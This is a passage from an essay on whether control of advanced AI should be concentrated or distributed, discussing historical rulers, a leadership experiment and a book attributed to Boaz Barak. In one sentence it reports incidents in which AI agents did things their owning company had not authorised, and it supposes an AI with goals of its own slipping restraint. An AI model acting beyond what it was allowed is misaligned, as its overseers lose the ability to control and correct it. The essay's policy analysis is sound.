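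No ruler has ever been this secure, so history can't settle the question, but the available evidence gives little reason for confidence. At Lushan, Mao's defence minister gave him an honest answer and Mao punished him for it, though he may have done so because he feared a rival. In Bendahan's laboratory experiment, leaders had no rivals and nothing to fear from their followers, yet even those who scored well on honesty became more corrupt as the game went on. The argument also leaves out how somebody would win sole control. If the struggle favours ruthless people, the winner's chance of doing something catastrophic could be far above 1 per cent. At 10 per cent, one controller would be about as dangerous as the 1,000 controllers whose rivals stop 99 per cent of attempts.

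The case for concentration depends most of all on the AI system being obedient. If the system has goals of its own, leaving it without rivals removes one of the few things that might hold it back. The summer's incidents give reason to worry, because the agents worked for a single company that owned every machine they were supposed to run on, and they still did things it had not authorised.

In *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak argues against centralised control of any kind. Barak is a computer scientist at Harvard who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, but he says the views are his own. He thinks power over AI could easily end up in a few hands, because the most capable systems need huge, expensive data centres and because governments and companies will be tempted to let these systems decide more and more. But he thinks people can refuse this. He argues that no party should have a monopoly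 on intelligence, not even an AI that seems to have good character.

Barak's main evidence is political. He writes that the United States has done well for 250 years because its system of checks and balances did not depend on having saints or geniuses as presidents. Governments have also used real dangers to take away people's freedom. There were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency did face terrorists, but he thinks that in hindsight the loss of liberty was not worth it. He doubts that temporarily concentrating power would lead to a decentralised future, since violent revolutions often end in authoritarian rule.

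These are good reasons to distrust anyone who asks for sole control in the name of safety, but they don't show that wide distribution would be safe. Past spies and terrorists could do only limited damage, so a free society could survive missing some of them. Barak recommends building safeguards and testing how well they work, and accepts that perfect safety is impossible. But if attackers gain a large advantage from AI, a country might not survive its first mistake. Barak also describes hobbyists in the 1970s who hoped that small, cheap computers would take power away from large institutions, but he acknowledges that AI systems have so far been getting bigger and more expensive.

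Several governments or companies could each control advanced AI systems and inspect one another's. This middle option would avoid a single ruler and leave far fewer possible attackers than giving everybody control would. It would be the better arrangement only if the controllers were independent, which they would not be if they all relied on copies of the same model.
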